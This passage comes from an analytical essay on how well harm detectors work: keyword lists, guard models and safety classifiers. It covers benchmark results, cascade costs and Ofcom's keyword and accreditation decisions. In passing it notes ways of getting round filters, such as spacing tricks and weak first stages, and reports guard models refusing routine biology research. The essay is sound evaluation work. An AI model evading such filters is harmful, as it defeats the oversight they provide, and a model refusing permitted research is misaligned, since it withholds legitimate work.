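| Chatbot | Unsafe replies, no filter | With OpenAI's service | Expected if errors were independent |
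|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 33.4% |

The service blocked the same 506 queries, nearly half of the total, with each chatbot. It prevented almost half of OpenBioLLM's unsafe replies but apparently none of Llama 3.1's, which numbered only 18. An organisation therefore has to measure how many unsafe replies a filter prevents with the chatbot it will protect, and repeat the measurement when it changes chatbots. The Llama result is the least certain, because a language model judged the replies and disagreed with human labels on 9% of a sample, far more than the 1.6% of Llama's replies that it judged unsafe.

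The guard models brought unsafe replies down to 0.2% or less for every chatbot in the table, but they also removed helpful advice. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous question about drugs can still tell the user to call a doctor, while a filter that blocks the question first sends only a standard refusal. On a scale that rewards safe and helpful replies, Llama 3.1 scored 96.2 on its own and 1.3 when Llama Guard screened the questions first. Recall doesn't measure this loss, so anyone considering a replacement should list everything the old safeguard does besides stopping harm.

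Li and colleagues say they wrote the queries so that simple keyword rules couldn't filter them, but they didn't test any such rules. The 46% figure doesn't apply to a word list, but the lesson about marginal catch does, because it depends on which requests the filter and the chatbot each miss, however the filter works.

### Specialised detectors and general models

The obvious rival to a specialised detector is now a general language model asked whether a request is harmful. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared the two on the BELLS benchmark, in tests from January and February 2025. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both direct and disguised harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 67% of direct and 78% of disguised harmful prompts and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Because GPT-4 caught more harmful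 prompts and raised fewer false alarms, the two can be compared without matching their false-alarm rates. GPT-4 may have had a small advantage, though, because it also produced the initial labels.

They ranked the systems by a single score:

BELLS score = ¼ × recall on disguised prompts + ¼ × recall on direct prompts + ½ × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A program that never flags anything scores 0.5. LLM Guard, another specialised detector, scored 0.70 because it caught 80% of the disguised harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, but it caught almost none of the direct ones. (The paper's main table has these two recall figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since the results by category show the low figure for direct prompts.) An organisation that replaced a general filter with LLM Guard because of that score would have let through nearly every direct harmful prompt.

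The results had changed by 2026, when *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems on a new version of the benchmark. For ordinary harmful requests, the specialised Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms among 300 harmless prompts, and the best general model caught 93.5%. Specialised systems were typically about five times as fast. General models were better at judging requests in jailbreak form, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions written that way, with a median rate of 14% compared with 50% for specialised detectors. Some operators wouldn't mind the extra false alarms, since few people have a reason to put a harmless question in that form.

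Waibl and colleagues ran the systems on the same prompts and used a paired test, which is the right design for finding differences. But they describe the leading systems as matching each other because the test found no significant difference. Ministral 3B, a small general model in the leading group, caught 92.9%, two points less than Qwen3Guard. An organisation that would accept a loss of at most two points could not accept Ministral 3B as a replacement on this evidence, because the plausible range of losses must extend beyond the two points observed.

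Even a shared set of prompts can favour one of the systems being compared. In an early run, Ministral scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. The researchers had used another model from the same company, Mistral, to write some of the harmful prompts. After they paraphrased those prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. Collecting a test set by keyword would favour a word list in a similar way.

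Neither benchmark reports a result for a plain keyword list. Both groups of systems in BELLS-O are trained models, and *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* credits general ability over "handcrafted rules or specialized training" without testing the rules separately. The benchmarks still set a standard for comparison, because a word list would now have to compete with openly available models that catch over 90% of plainly worded harmful requests, raise few false alarms and take less than a second.

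### Rules as a first stage

A word list can also decide which texts a more expensive safeguard examines, as in O'Brien and colleagues' filter for training data. This can let more harm through than replacing the safeguard with the word list would. The table uses the counts from the example with 1,000 harmful requests.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|
| Safeguard alone | 900 |
| Either one can block a request | 920 |
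| Detector replaces the safeguard | 700 |
| Safeguard checks only what the detector flags | 680 |

In the last arrangement, the system stops a request only if both catch it. The benefit is fewer false alarms and a lower cost. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, estimate that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the system. With a first stage, the cost becomes

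total cost = cost of first stage + share of harmless requests sent on × cost of second stage.

If a word list costs practically nothing and sends on 8% of harmless requests, the extra cost falls from 25% to 2%. (The formula ignores harmful requests because they are a tiny share of normal traffic.)

Cunningham and colleagues found that a good first stage can cut the compute used for monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. However, their first stages were trained classifiers, and the best ones reused the chatbot's own activations. They put the compute for a simple probe at roughly 0.1% of the chatbot's, an illustrative figure because the true one is confidential. For a developer with access to the activations, a word list would save almost no compute compared with a probe. A word list makes more sense for a company that rents a chatbot and sees only the text.

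Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a weak first stage may be the easiest part of the system to attack. They did not test their own system against people trying to defeat it. Such testing matters more for a word list, because its decisions are easier to predict than a probe's.

The evidence for a first stage is fairly easy to collect. An organisation that runs the expensive safeguard on everything can take the harmful requests it stopped last month and count how many the word list would have sent on. In the example this is 680 of 900, or 76%, so the organisation would lose about a quarter of its current protection. It doesn't need to search for harmful requests that the safeguard missed, because those get through with or without the list. After the change, it should keep sending a random sample of the requests the list clears to the safeguard, or it won't notice when people start using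 words that aren't on the list.

### Rules as a backstop

A word list can instead run beside the main safeguard and block a few fixed things, such as the address of a known scam site. The safeguard still checks every request, so low recall in the list does no damage. The list needs to match its patterns reliably, raise few false alarms on live traffic and catch something that the safeguard misses. A list can easily fail the last requirement. Chen and colleagues found that adding a list of names to their trained filter brought no consistent improvement.

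To check whether a keyword list adds anything to a safeguard, an organisation can run the list on harmful requests the safeguard missed. If the list catches none of 100, it probably catches fewer than 4% of such requests in general, and the organisation could drop it. If the list is a backup in case the safeguard goes offline or the vendor changes it, the right test is what the list catches with the safeguard switched off.

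A general sample is also a poor test of a very narrow rule. A single scam address will almost never appear among 100 randomly chosen misses, even if the rule works perfectly. It's more informative to check whether the address still appears in live messages and whether the main safeguard already blocks those messages.

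## How regulators have judged keyword detection

An organisation can test a word list on its own messages before using it, but a regulator that recommends word lists has to decide for many platforms with different users and kinds of harm. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, faced this decision when it wrote its first code of practice on illegal content. The code offers a safe harbour, meaning that Ofcom treats platforms that follow it as having met the duties it covers. If the code recommended a poor detector, a platform could comply by running it even if it caught very little.

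### The fraud keyword proposal

In November 2023, Ofcom proposed keyword detection for one kind of fraud. Large platforms with a medium or high risk of fraud would have searched public posts for offers of "articles for use in frauds", such as stolen financial credentials. The draft code in Ofcom's *Annex 7 illegal harms consultation* describes how a platform would have built and checked its list:

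1. Choose words that people are unlikely to use except to commit the offence, drawing on expert advice and past moderation decisions.
2. Run the words on a sample of the platform's own content and review what they flag.
3. Remove any word that people can be expected to use for other purposes too.
4. Review the list at least every six months, or sooner if there is evidence that it raises many false alarms or misses a lot.
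5. Between reviews, have moderators read a sample of the flagged posts and record what share are false positives.

The rules allowed combinations of words. On its own, "CVV", the security code on a bank card, would fail the third step because shoppers ask where to find it, but it might pass when combined with "fresh" and "for sale".

A platform that followed these steps would probably have produced a short, precise list, similar to the cut-down Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues recommend for hate speech. The platform would have been less sure of the list's precision than one might expect from the procedure, because very specific words are rare. If a word appears in one post in a million, a random sample of 100,000 posts has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Even if a word flags 20 posts and all of them are criminal, up to 14% of its flags could be wrong in the long run.

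The platform would have learned much less about recall, because in all of these tests people read only flagged posts. The draft relied on moderators, user reports and "trusted flaggers" such as the City of London Police to find what the list missed. User reports may work reasonably well for abuse, because the target has a reason to complain, but someone shopping for stolen card details has no reason to report the seller.

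The fifth step would also have understated precision, because Ofcom wanted moderators to concentrate on flagged posts that were likely to be false positives. Reading those posts helps moderators find bad keywords, but it inflates the measured share of false positives. Suppose a list flags 10,000 posts, of which 2,000 look doubtful and 8,000 look clear. If 40% of the doubtful posts and 5% of the clear ones are harmless, the true share of false positives is 12%. Moderators who read 800 doubtful posts and 200 clear ones will find 330 false positives, a share of 33%. The platform could correct this by weighting the two groups by size, but Ofcom's draft asked it to record only the share among the posts that moderators had read.

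Platforms would also have had to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" and record how they did it. They were to consider how common the offence was on the platform, how many flags were wrong, and how well they could catch mistakes before taking posts down. These are the right things to consider, but a platform that has measured only precision can't balance it against recall.

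### What Ofcom and its respondents knew about accuracy

Ofcom's *Volume 2 service design and user choice*, part of its December 2024 decision, explains the original case for the measure. Evidence indicated that criminals who offer these articles tend to use very specific keywords, so Ofcom thought standard keyword detection could find the offers quickly and at scale. This is a reason to expect good precision, at least until the criminals change their vocabulary. Ofcom's account gives no measured error rates.

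Ofcom also considered more advanced methods, including machine learning, but did not propose them because there was little evidence on their accuracy. It seems to have held these methods to a higher standard than keyword detection. It may be reasonable to assume that a list of very specific terms is precise, but its recall was as unproven as a classifier's.

Many respondents doubted the measure would work. The consumer group Which?, the fraud-prevention body Cifas and others called keyword detection outdated and said that criminals change their terms to get around it. Reddit argued that curating a list by hand doesn't scale and risks many false positives. Meta said keywords could be useful in some contexts but would not be effective alone. Google and the trade association techUK said platforms already use more sophisticated tools.

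Platforms' objections deserve some suspicion because platforms have an interest in avoiding new obligations. Cifas, Which? and Innovate Finance don't share that interest. Innovate Finance wanted stringent rules for platforms because so much fraud starts there, but it objected that Ofcom was prescribing one technique for one sub-offence instead of dealing with fraud as a whole.

Several respondents feared that the safe harbour would make things worse, because a platform with a good fraud classifier might stop investing in it if a keyword list was enough to comply. That platform would be relying on the fourth claim, that a detector can replace another safeguard. Ofcom never claimed that keywords could replace classifiers, but a platform that wanted to save money could have read its recommendation that way.

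The Financial Conduct Authority worried that a review every six months could leave problems unaddressed for too long, and Cifas said that a list works only if its owner knows which terms criminals are currently using. Microsoft asked whether platforms would have an authoritative, up-to-date source of keywords. The Integrity Institute noted that the measure assumed keywords would be available in several languages.

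Others also supported keyword detection, and some went further than Ofcom had. Snap wanted platforms to use it more broadly for illegal content. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, noted that platforms already use keyword lists to find content about suicide and self-harm, and argued that the risk of many false positives should not outweigh the benefit of reducing people's exposure to that content. This argument depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it could be right for suicide content and wrong for fraud.

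Ofcom observed that the critics had provided no evidence that keyword detection was "entirely unusable" for this purpose. That is true, but not being entirely unusable is a very low bar for a recommendation. Ofcom's published summary of the responses contains no precision or recall figures from either side. The most useful figure would have been how much a keyword list catches that a platform's existing tools miss. The proposal covered only large platforms, which are the most likely to have better tools already, so that figure may well have been small. Google, Meta or Reddit could have measured it by running a list on their own posts.

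### Why Ofcom dropped it

Ofcom left the measure out of the December 2024 code, saying it was not proceeding "now" and "at this stage". It said that, given the concerns about efficacy, it would rather work on a broader set of proposals for automated detection than spend more time on this one.

The decision is therefore weak evidence against keyword detection. Ofcom made it because the proposal had thin support and Ofcom had a better use for its time, not because it had tested a keyword list and found that it failed. The decision is a little more informative about the evidence available in 2024, because a year of consultation with banks, platforms and fraud specialists apparently produced no published measurement good enough to settle the matter.

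Ofcom did keep another rule-based detector in the same code. It recommends that certain platforms compare the links people post with a list of web addresses known to host child sexual abuse material. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, had warned that automated moderation often removes lawful content, but Ofcom expected exact matching of addresses to be highly accurate, so that errors would come mostly from the list. Its safeguards therefore require the organisation that supplies the list to have expertise in identifying such material, verify each address before adding it, and regularly remove addresses that no longer qualify.

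This reasoning doesn't carry over to keywords. Someone can open a web page, see that it contains abuse and list its address, which will then mean the same thing in nearly every post. Nobody can check a word this way, because the next person to use it may be a journalist or a worried customer. Address lists can also fail, as Ofcom acknowledges. The host may have deleted the material since the last review, or the list may cover a whole domain that also contains lawful pages.

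Evidence of recall was thin here too. The Internet Watch Foundation, which maintains such a list, called the approach extremely effective against known material. It cited three companies whose UK networks had blocked 8.8 million attempts to reach listed pages in one month. That count indicates heavy demand for the listed pages, but it doesn't measure what share of all abuse pages the list covered. The foundation also cited Converge, a broadband company that blocked 1.9 billion requests to illegal or harmful sites of various kinds in 2022 and 9.8 billion in 2023. Converge attributed the rise partly to 198,000 additions to its list, so the number of blocked requests can grow even when the amount of harm does not.

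Ofcom acknowledges that matching addresses against a list cannot find new material. It accepts this rule-based detector for a narrow task, based on evidence suited to that task.

### The 2025 proposals

The broader consultation ran from 30 June to 20 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on updated draft Illegal Content Codes*. It again included keyword detection, as one option among several. The law firm Bates Wells describes a proposal that some providers assess what automated tools, including AI classifiers and keyword detection, could do against fraud, incitement to violence and other harms. Mondaq's *Ofcom consults on additional online safety measures* reports that these providers would have to adopt new technology where it is "available and effective".

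This is an improvement because it moves the decision from the regulator to the provider, which can test a list on its own posts. But much then depends on what counts as effective. A keyword list with 90% precision and 5% recall is usually right when it flags a post, but it misses 95% of the fraud, so it would not work as a platform's main defence. Even a list with respectable recall may add nothing if the provider already runs a classifier that catches the same posts.

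Regulators have moved faster on hash-matching, which recognises copies of known images by their digital fingerprints. MLex's *UK draft intimate image abuse detection rules to start parliamentary scrutiny* (2026) reports that Ofcom confirmed a hash-matching measure for non-consensual intimate images in mid-May 2026, and draft amendments to the codes went before Parliament on 1 June. The amendments combine the existing measures with this new one, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments to the illegal content codes of practice*, but they do not bring back keyword detection.

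By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits general monitoring obligations, according to SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, so an EU regulator would find it hard to require platforms to scan every post for keywords, however accurate the list.

### Accuracy standards for technology that Ofcom can require

Ofcom has a stronger power over terrorism content and child sexual exploitation and abuse content. Its *Consultation* (2024) explains that Ofcom can order a platform to use a particular technology by issuing a Technology Notice. The technology must first meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government sets after advice from Ofcom.

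Ofcom's *Technology Notices consultation*, which opened in December 2024, considered two ways to assess a product. In both, assessors would audit evidence from the product's developer. The second added independent performance testing, in which Ofcom or a third party would run all products of the same type on the same dataset.

Ofcom advised an audit-based standard on 8 May 2026. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom rejected mandatory independent testing. The standard therefore relies on documents, which must include results from tests that the developer runs on data it chooses.

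The draft standard, in Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), has four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each contains several objectives, and the developer answers a set of questions about each objective. An answer earns 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and nothing if it is missing or appears misleading. The score for an objective is

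score = points earned / (5 × number of questions) × 100.

A product needs at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each principle. It also needs an overall score of at least 60, but any product that meets the minimum for each principle will meet this one too, because the overall score is a weighted average of the four principles.

The 80 is a grade for evidence, not the percentage of harmful content the product catches. The draft sets no minimum recall and no maximum false positive rate. Developers must report the false positive rate along with "other appropriate performance metrics", and show that the product can detect the content in question. An assessor could presumably give a low grade to a product with terrible results, but assessors could disagree about which results are terrible.

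Suppose the developer of a word list for terrorism content applies, and each objective under technical performance has four questions. The list could pass with these grades:

| Objective | Grades | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Dataset quality | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Reproducible performance | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100 | 40 |
| Comparison with expert judgement | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 40 | 40 |
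| Technical performance as a whole | 52 of 80 points | 65 | 60 |

A word list easily gets full marks for reproducibility because it always gives the same verdict on the same text. Precision and recall can't be more trustworthy than the test data, so even a thorough report on them is worth little if the developer collected the texts by searching for the listed words. In this example, the product passes even though three of the four answers about the data have notable limitations. A higher pass mark for dataset quality would fix this.

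Robustness has a similar gap. One of its five objectives covers manipulation of the product, such as the added spaces that got past Twitch's AutoMod. The other four cover areas such as secure development and recovery from failures, where a simple program should do well. The program's developer would need a score of only 40 for resisting manipulation and could make up the rest on the other four.

In the audit, an assessor who reads how a developer gathered its data can notice that every harmful text contains a listed word, which would not be visible from the recall figure alone. The assessor can also inspect the list. The audit would be a good way to reject a developer who has done no serious testing, but it would not help much in determining which of two carefully documented products catches more.

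### What independent testing would have added

If Ofcom had run every product on the same texts, it could have compared which items each one caught and worked out what a word list adds to a classifier. Ofcom had looked into what this would require, including how to find illegal and harmless material that developers had not already used. The National Crime Agency asked who could legally supply and store such a dataset, which is a serious problem for images of child abuse but a smaller one for text about terrorism.

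The agency also wanted explicit ratios of illegal to harmless content. In its replies to respondents, Ofcom agreed that the balance matters and said a test set would ideally reflect that most content on real services is harmless. A fixed ratio isn't strictly necessary, because testers can recalculate precision for any prevalence.

Testing a word list for false alarms requires a very large number of harmless items. A list that raises no false alarms on 10,000 of them could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.03%. On a platform with ten million harmless posts a day, that rate would produce as many as 3,000 wrong flags daily.

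Ofcom also said that the audit doesn't make developers use a common dataset because there would be no straightforward way to know whether a developer had run the test honestly or had processed the data to improve the result. This objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly when developers test themselves on data they chose, so taken alone it supports independent testing.

The government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September, following Ofcom's advice. Until then Ofcom could not use its power to issue notices, and it had issued none by the end of 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices*.

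Accreditation applies to individual products. Cyacomb, a company that makes detection software, suggested that Ofcom accredit hash-matching as a general technique. Ofcom refused, partly because the standards are meant to show that a particular developer has taken care over accuracy. The same reasoning would rule out accrediting keyword detection as a technique, because the accuracy of a keyword product depends on which words are on its list. A developer can change that list quickly, and Ofcom has not yet decided how software updates will affect accreditation.

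Accreditation also comes before anyone knows which platform will use the product. X asked for continuous evaluation on its own service, but Ofcom replied only that it would consider independent compatibility testing when deciding whether to issue a notice to a particular platform. For a word list, compatibility testing would be more important than accreditation, because it could use the platform's own posts.

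## How much a passed or failed proxy test should count

A proxy test measures something that stands in for the harm or setting people care about. An outside dataset may stand in for a platform's own messages, or an exam may stand in for dangerous knowledge. Almost all the tests described so far are proxy tests, and their results can justify anything from a large change of mind to none.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

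odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if the claim is false.

If a bad detector would probably have scored just as high, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the score should hardly change anyone's mind.

### A worked example

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a detector is a general harm classifier. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Call the detector good if the claim is true and poor if it is false. A good detector passes a certain test 90% of the time. A poor one passes 60% of the time, because the harmful texts in the test share words with its list. The odds then become

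after a pass: 0.43 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.64, or a probability of 39%

after a failure: 0.43 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.11, or a probability of 10%.

(To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.) The table compares this test with two others.

| Test | Good detector passes | Poor detector passes | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the list | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
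| Shares no words with the list | 90% | 10% | 79% | 5% |
| Shares no words, but its labels don't match the claim | 50% | 10% | 68% | 19% |

If the detector and the benchmark share vocabulary, a pass is almost no evidence that the detector is good, but a failure is strong evidence that it isn't, because the test was easy. If their labels don't match, even a good detector fails half the time, so a failure lowers the probability that the detector is good only to 19%. A pass is still fairly convincing in that case, because few poor detectors would pass.

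A starting probability of 30% is generous for a word list. A pass on the best test in the table raises a starting probability of 5% to only 32%.

Evaluators usually have to guess how likely a poor detector is to pass a proxy test, but they can improve the guess by running detectors they know to be poor, such as a short list of insults or a program that flags everything. The model card *Shieldstral 1.0* reports an F1 of 99.4% on HarmBench prompts for Shieldstral, a guard model Mistral released in August 2026. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so unless Mistral added harmless ones, a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that Shieldstral rarely misses such requests, but no evidence that it can tell them from harmless ones.

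Some tests are too easy to separate good systems from poor ones. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined four datasets that measure whether chatbots refuse harmful requests in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every chatbot passed almost every item.

Several passes provide less evidence if the tests share a flaw. Three passes with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability that a detector is good from 30% to 59% if the tests were independent. But if researchers collected all three datasets with the same search terms, a poor detector that passes one test will probably pass the others, and the probability should stay close to the 39% that a single pass would give.

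### Finding out why a detector failed

When a detector fails a proxy test, its builders can usually think of an innocent explanation. The four main ones each predict something the others don't.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The test defines harm differently | People relabel a mix of errors and correct verdicts by the detector's own definition, without knowing which are which | Most of the errors disappear and few new ones appear |
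| The test uses a different type of text | Someone rewrites the missed items in the style of the intended setting and keeps the content | The detector catches the rewritten items |
| The threshold is wrong | Evaluators choose a new cut-off on half of the test and measure errors on the other half | Both error rates become acceptable |
| The detector has a real blind spot | Evaluators find what the misses have in common and write new pairs of texts with and without it | The detector misses the new texts that have the feature and catches those that don't |

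Datasets also differ in how they define harms other than hate speech. *Shieldstral* (2026), Mistral's technical report, describes public safety datasets whose labels range from a plain "safe" or "unsafe" to detailed categories. To train on all of them, the team wrote separate instructions for each dataset, including how strict to be, with strict instructions for jailbreaks and lenient ones for general response quality.

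Relabelling only the items where a detector disagrees with the labels biases its score upward. Suppose a detector agrees with the labels on 800 of 1,000 items, and the people who relabel them make random mistakes on 5%. If they check only the 200 disagreements, they will overturn about 10 and raise the score from 80% to 81%. If they check everything, they will also overturn about 40 of the agreements, and the score will fall to 77%.

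Mistral's team used a language model to check its training labels and discarded items where the model disagreed with the label. This is sensible for training data, but doing the same with test data could remove the items that models find hard.

A poorly chosen threshold can explain a failed test only if the detector produces a score, which a plain word list does not. For detectors that do, evaluators can calculate the AUC, the probability that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. If recall is low but the AUC is high, lowering the threshold may fix the problem, but no threshold will if the AUC is near 50%.

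Several explanations can be true at once. Of 60 misses, for example, relabelling might remove 15 and a better cut-off might recover 10, leaving 35 unexplained.

The explanations for a failed test also have different implications for the detector. If the labels or the cut-off were wrong, the detector may still be a general classifier. If the texts were of an unfamiliar type, it may work well in its intended setting, but builders who offer this explanation concede that it isn't general.

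### Pass marks and excuses

Before the test, builders should write down which excuses for a failure they will accept and how they will check each one. Suppose they use the best test from the worked example, where a pass would raise the probability that the detector is good from 30% to 79%, but they excuse half of all failures. A good detector now passes or gets excused 95% of the time, and a poor one 55% of the time. Someone who hears only that the detector "held up" should raise that probability from 30% to about 43%.

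The pass mark also has to be set before the test is run, like the margin in a non-inferiority test. A stricter mark makes a pass more convincing and a failure less so. For example, if 60% of good detectors and 2% of poor ones reached the mark, a pass would raise the probability that a detector is good from 30% to 93%, while a failure would lower it to 15%.

No single passing score suits every use. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat may need 99%. Medical researchers sometimes call a model that predicts illness or death "validated" because its AUC exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, but *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) says that such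 criteria "lack scientific underpinning".

A moderator can still set a pass mark in advance, based on how many false alarms the staff can review and how much harm a miss would do. A mark of 0.7 copied from another field is based on neither.

### Retesting after a rewrite

When a word list fails a test, its builders can add a word from each text it missed. The new list will then pass the same test whether or not it is better at detecting harm, so the pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The original failure also counts for less, because the rewritten list is in effect a different detector. The builders need new texts to find out how good it is.

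Repeated attempts are a problem even if nobody copies words from the test. If each version of a poor detector has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five versions will pass. A demanding test therefore becomes fairly easy to pass when builders report only the successful version.

Trained models can score much lower on new prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Qwen3Guard-8B had an accuracy of 91% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 34% on 145 prompts written for the study. The paper suggests that the model had learned the peculiarities of the public prompts or had seen some of them in training. Greater difficulty alone is unlikely to explain the 57-point drop, because Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.3 points on the new prompts.

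The easiest way to have a fresh test ready is to divide a labelled dataset at random into several parts and set aside all but one. Each rewrite of the detector then uses up one part. As with any held-out test, all the parts share the peculiarities of the original dataset. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says that all its evaluation samples were held out from training, which rules out memorised answers but not this shared bias.

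### Six guard models and 73 biology tasks

LatchBio, a San Francisco company, tested six openly available guard models on biology shortly after Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers biosecurity benchmarks and audits to AI developers, according to its *Latch Biosecurity* page.

The tasks came from the benchmark in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), which was built for AI agents that can open files and run software. Its "red-team" tasks hide a hazard in attached data. In one, a user asks how to produce a protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is a toxin. The "routine" tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might.

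LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes the test of guard models. The company took 33 red-team and 40 routine tasks, pasted the data files into the text, ran each guard three times on each task and used the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, which accept a written policy, also received a policy about biological weapons. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of threats caught and the share of routine tasks accepted, so a program that accepts everything scores 50%.

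| Guard model | Threats caught | Routine tasks refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% | 48% |
| Shieldstral, at its most aggressive cut-off | 24% | over 50% | under 37% |

Qwen3Guard refused 14 of the 40 routine tasks and WildGuard refused 11. LatchBio also gives the share of all 73 tasks that each guard got right. Its figure of roughly 28% for Nemotron can't be correct if Nemotron caught 9% of threats and accepted 88% of routine tasks, because those rates give about 52%. Accepting every task would give 55%, and Llama Guard 4, the best of the six, got about 59%.

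Even Llama Guard 4's advantage is uncertain. With so few tasks, a guard that ignored the content would produce a gap as large as the one between 76% and 55% somewhat less than one time in ten. When Llama Guard 4 caught a threat, it usually labeled it "Code Interpreter Abuse". It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction 34 times on routine tasks and 3 times on threats. LatchBio suspects that the guard was reacting to the attached script or sequence file. Attaching a harmless file to a harmless request would test this.

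Of the four explanations for a failure, the wrong threshold is the easiest to rule out for Shieldstral. The threats had an average score of 0.005, so none can have come near Mistral's standard cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off doesn't help, because the AUC was 0.41. With 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, that AUC rules out a good ranking, but it doesn't establish LatchBio's conclusion that the ranking is backwards, because scores unrelated to the hazard could also produce it.

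A different definition of harm could explain some of the refusals. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe" and that no benchmark can prescribe a single correct refusal profile, so a cautious developer might want to block some of these tasks. The guards' labels are harder to defend. For example, Qwen3Guard classified a project to control malaria by altering mosquito genes as "Sexual Content".

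The sequence format probably explains many of the missed threats. Recognising a toxin from its sequence takes specialist knowledge or software, and the guards had no tools. WildGuard sometimes responded to long sequences by repeating itself or inventing DNA instead of giving a verdict. Running the guards again on plain-language descriptions of the same hazards could show whether they missed the threats because of the format or because they are poor at recognising biological weapons.

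LatchBio acknowledges the objection that its tasks lie outside some of the guards' training. Many of the guards cover weapons of mass destruction only in general terms, and only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly include biological weapons. LatchBio replies that training should include such tasks, because biological weapons are a central concern for many AI developers, and that evaluators should test safety classifiers on every kind of threat.

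The reply is right about general claims. If a guard fails on biology because nobody trained it on biology, the lack of training explains why it isn't a general harm detector. But the objection limits how much we can learn from the missed threats. Suppose a good general text classifier without tools would find enough of these hidden hazards to pass 20% of the time, and a poor one 2% of the time. If we initially thought there was a 30% chance that the classifier was good, a failure would lower that only to 26%.

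The refusals of routine work are stronger evidence against a general claim, because recognising an Ebola diagnostic as legitimate doesn't require analysing sequences. Five of the six guards refused each of four tasks, which involved *Salmonella*, malaria, multiple sclerosis and a virus that causes meningitis. LatchBio thinks the guards reacted to the names. It could test this by replacing each name with that of a harmless organism and changing nothing else.

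This problem would be worse for a word list, because the routine tasks contain many alarming terms and the red-team tasks were written to avoid them. A poor score here is therefore not a reliable estimate of how a list would do on ordinary messages.

Narrower claims about the guards can hold despite this test's results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 correctly classified 93.21% of a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as "how to kill a mosquito". The same guard refused 22 of 40 biology tasks, but that gives an organisation no reason to disregard the first result if it wants a guard to allow such everyday questions. The organisation would still have to test recall separately.

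The ranking of the guards also depends on the task. The Decoder reports an average F1 on public text benchmarks of 84.9% for Shieldstral and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4, but Llama Guard 4 ranked higher on LatchBio's tasks. Mistral's model card warns that reliability varies across domains and can drop on very long documents. The warning about long documents is specific enough to test, but someone could cite "uneven coverage" across domains to excuse almost any failure.

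### Whether any number of tests can support a general claim

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure a "general" ability. Their main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's builders started with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and excluded some for practical reasons such as licensing. High scores on the remaining tasks show that a model can do those tasks. Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks would solve the problem. They recommend using benchmarks for well-defined tasks, and using audits, systematic test suites and error analysis for broader questions.

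Safety benchmarks have similar gaps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks and, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was convenient. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed test only single exchanges with a model, so they can't reveal harm that builds up over a conversation.

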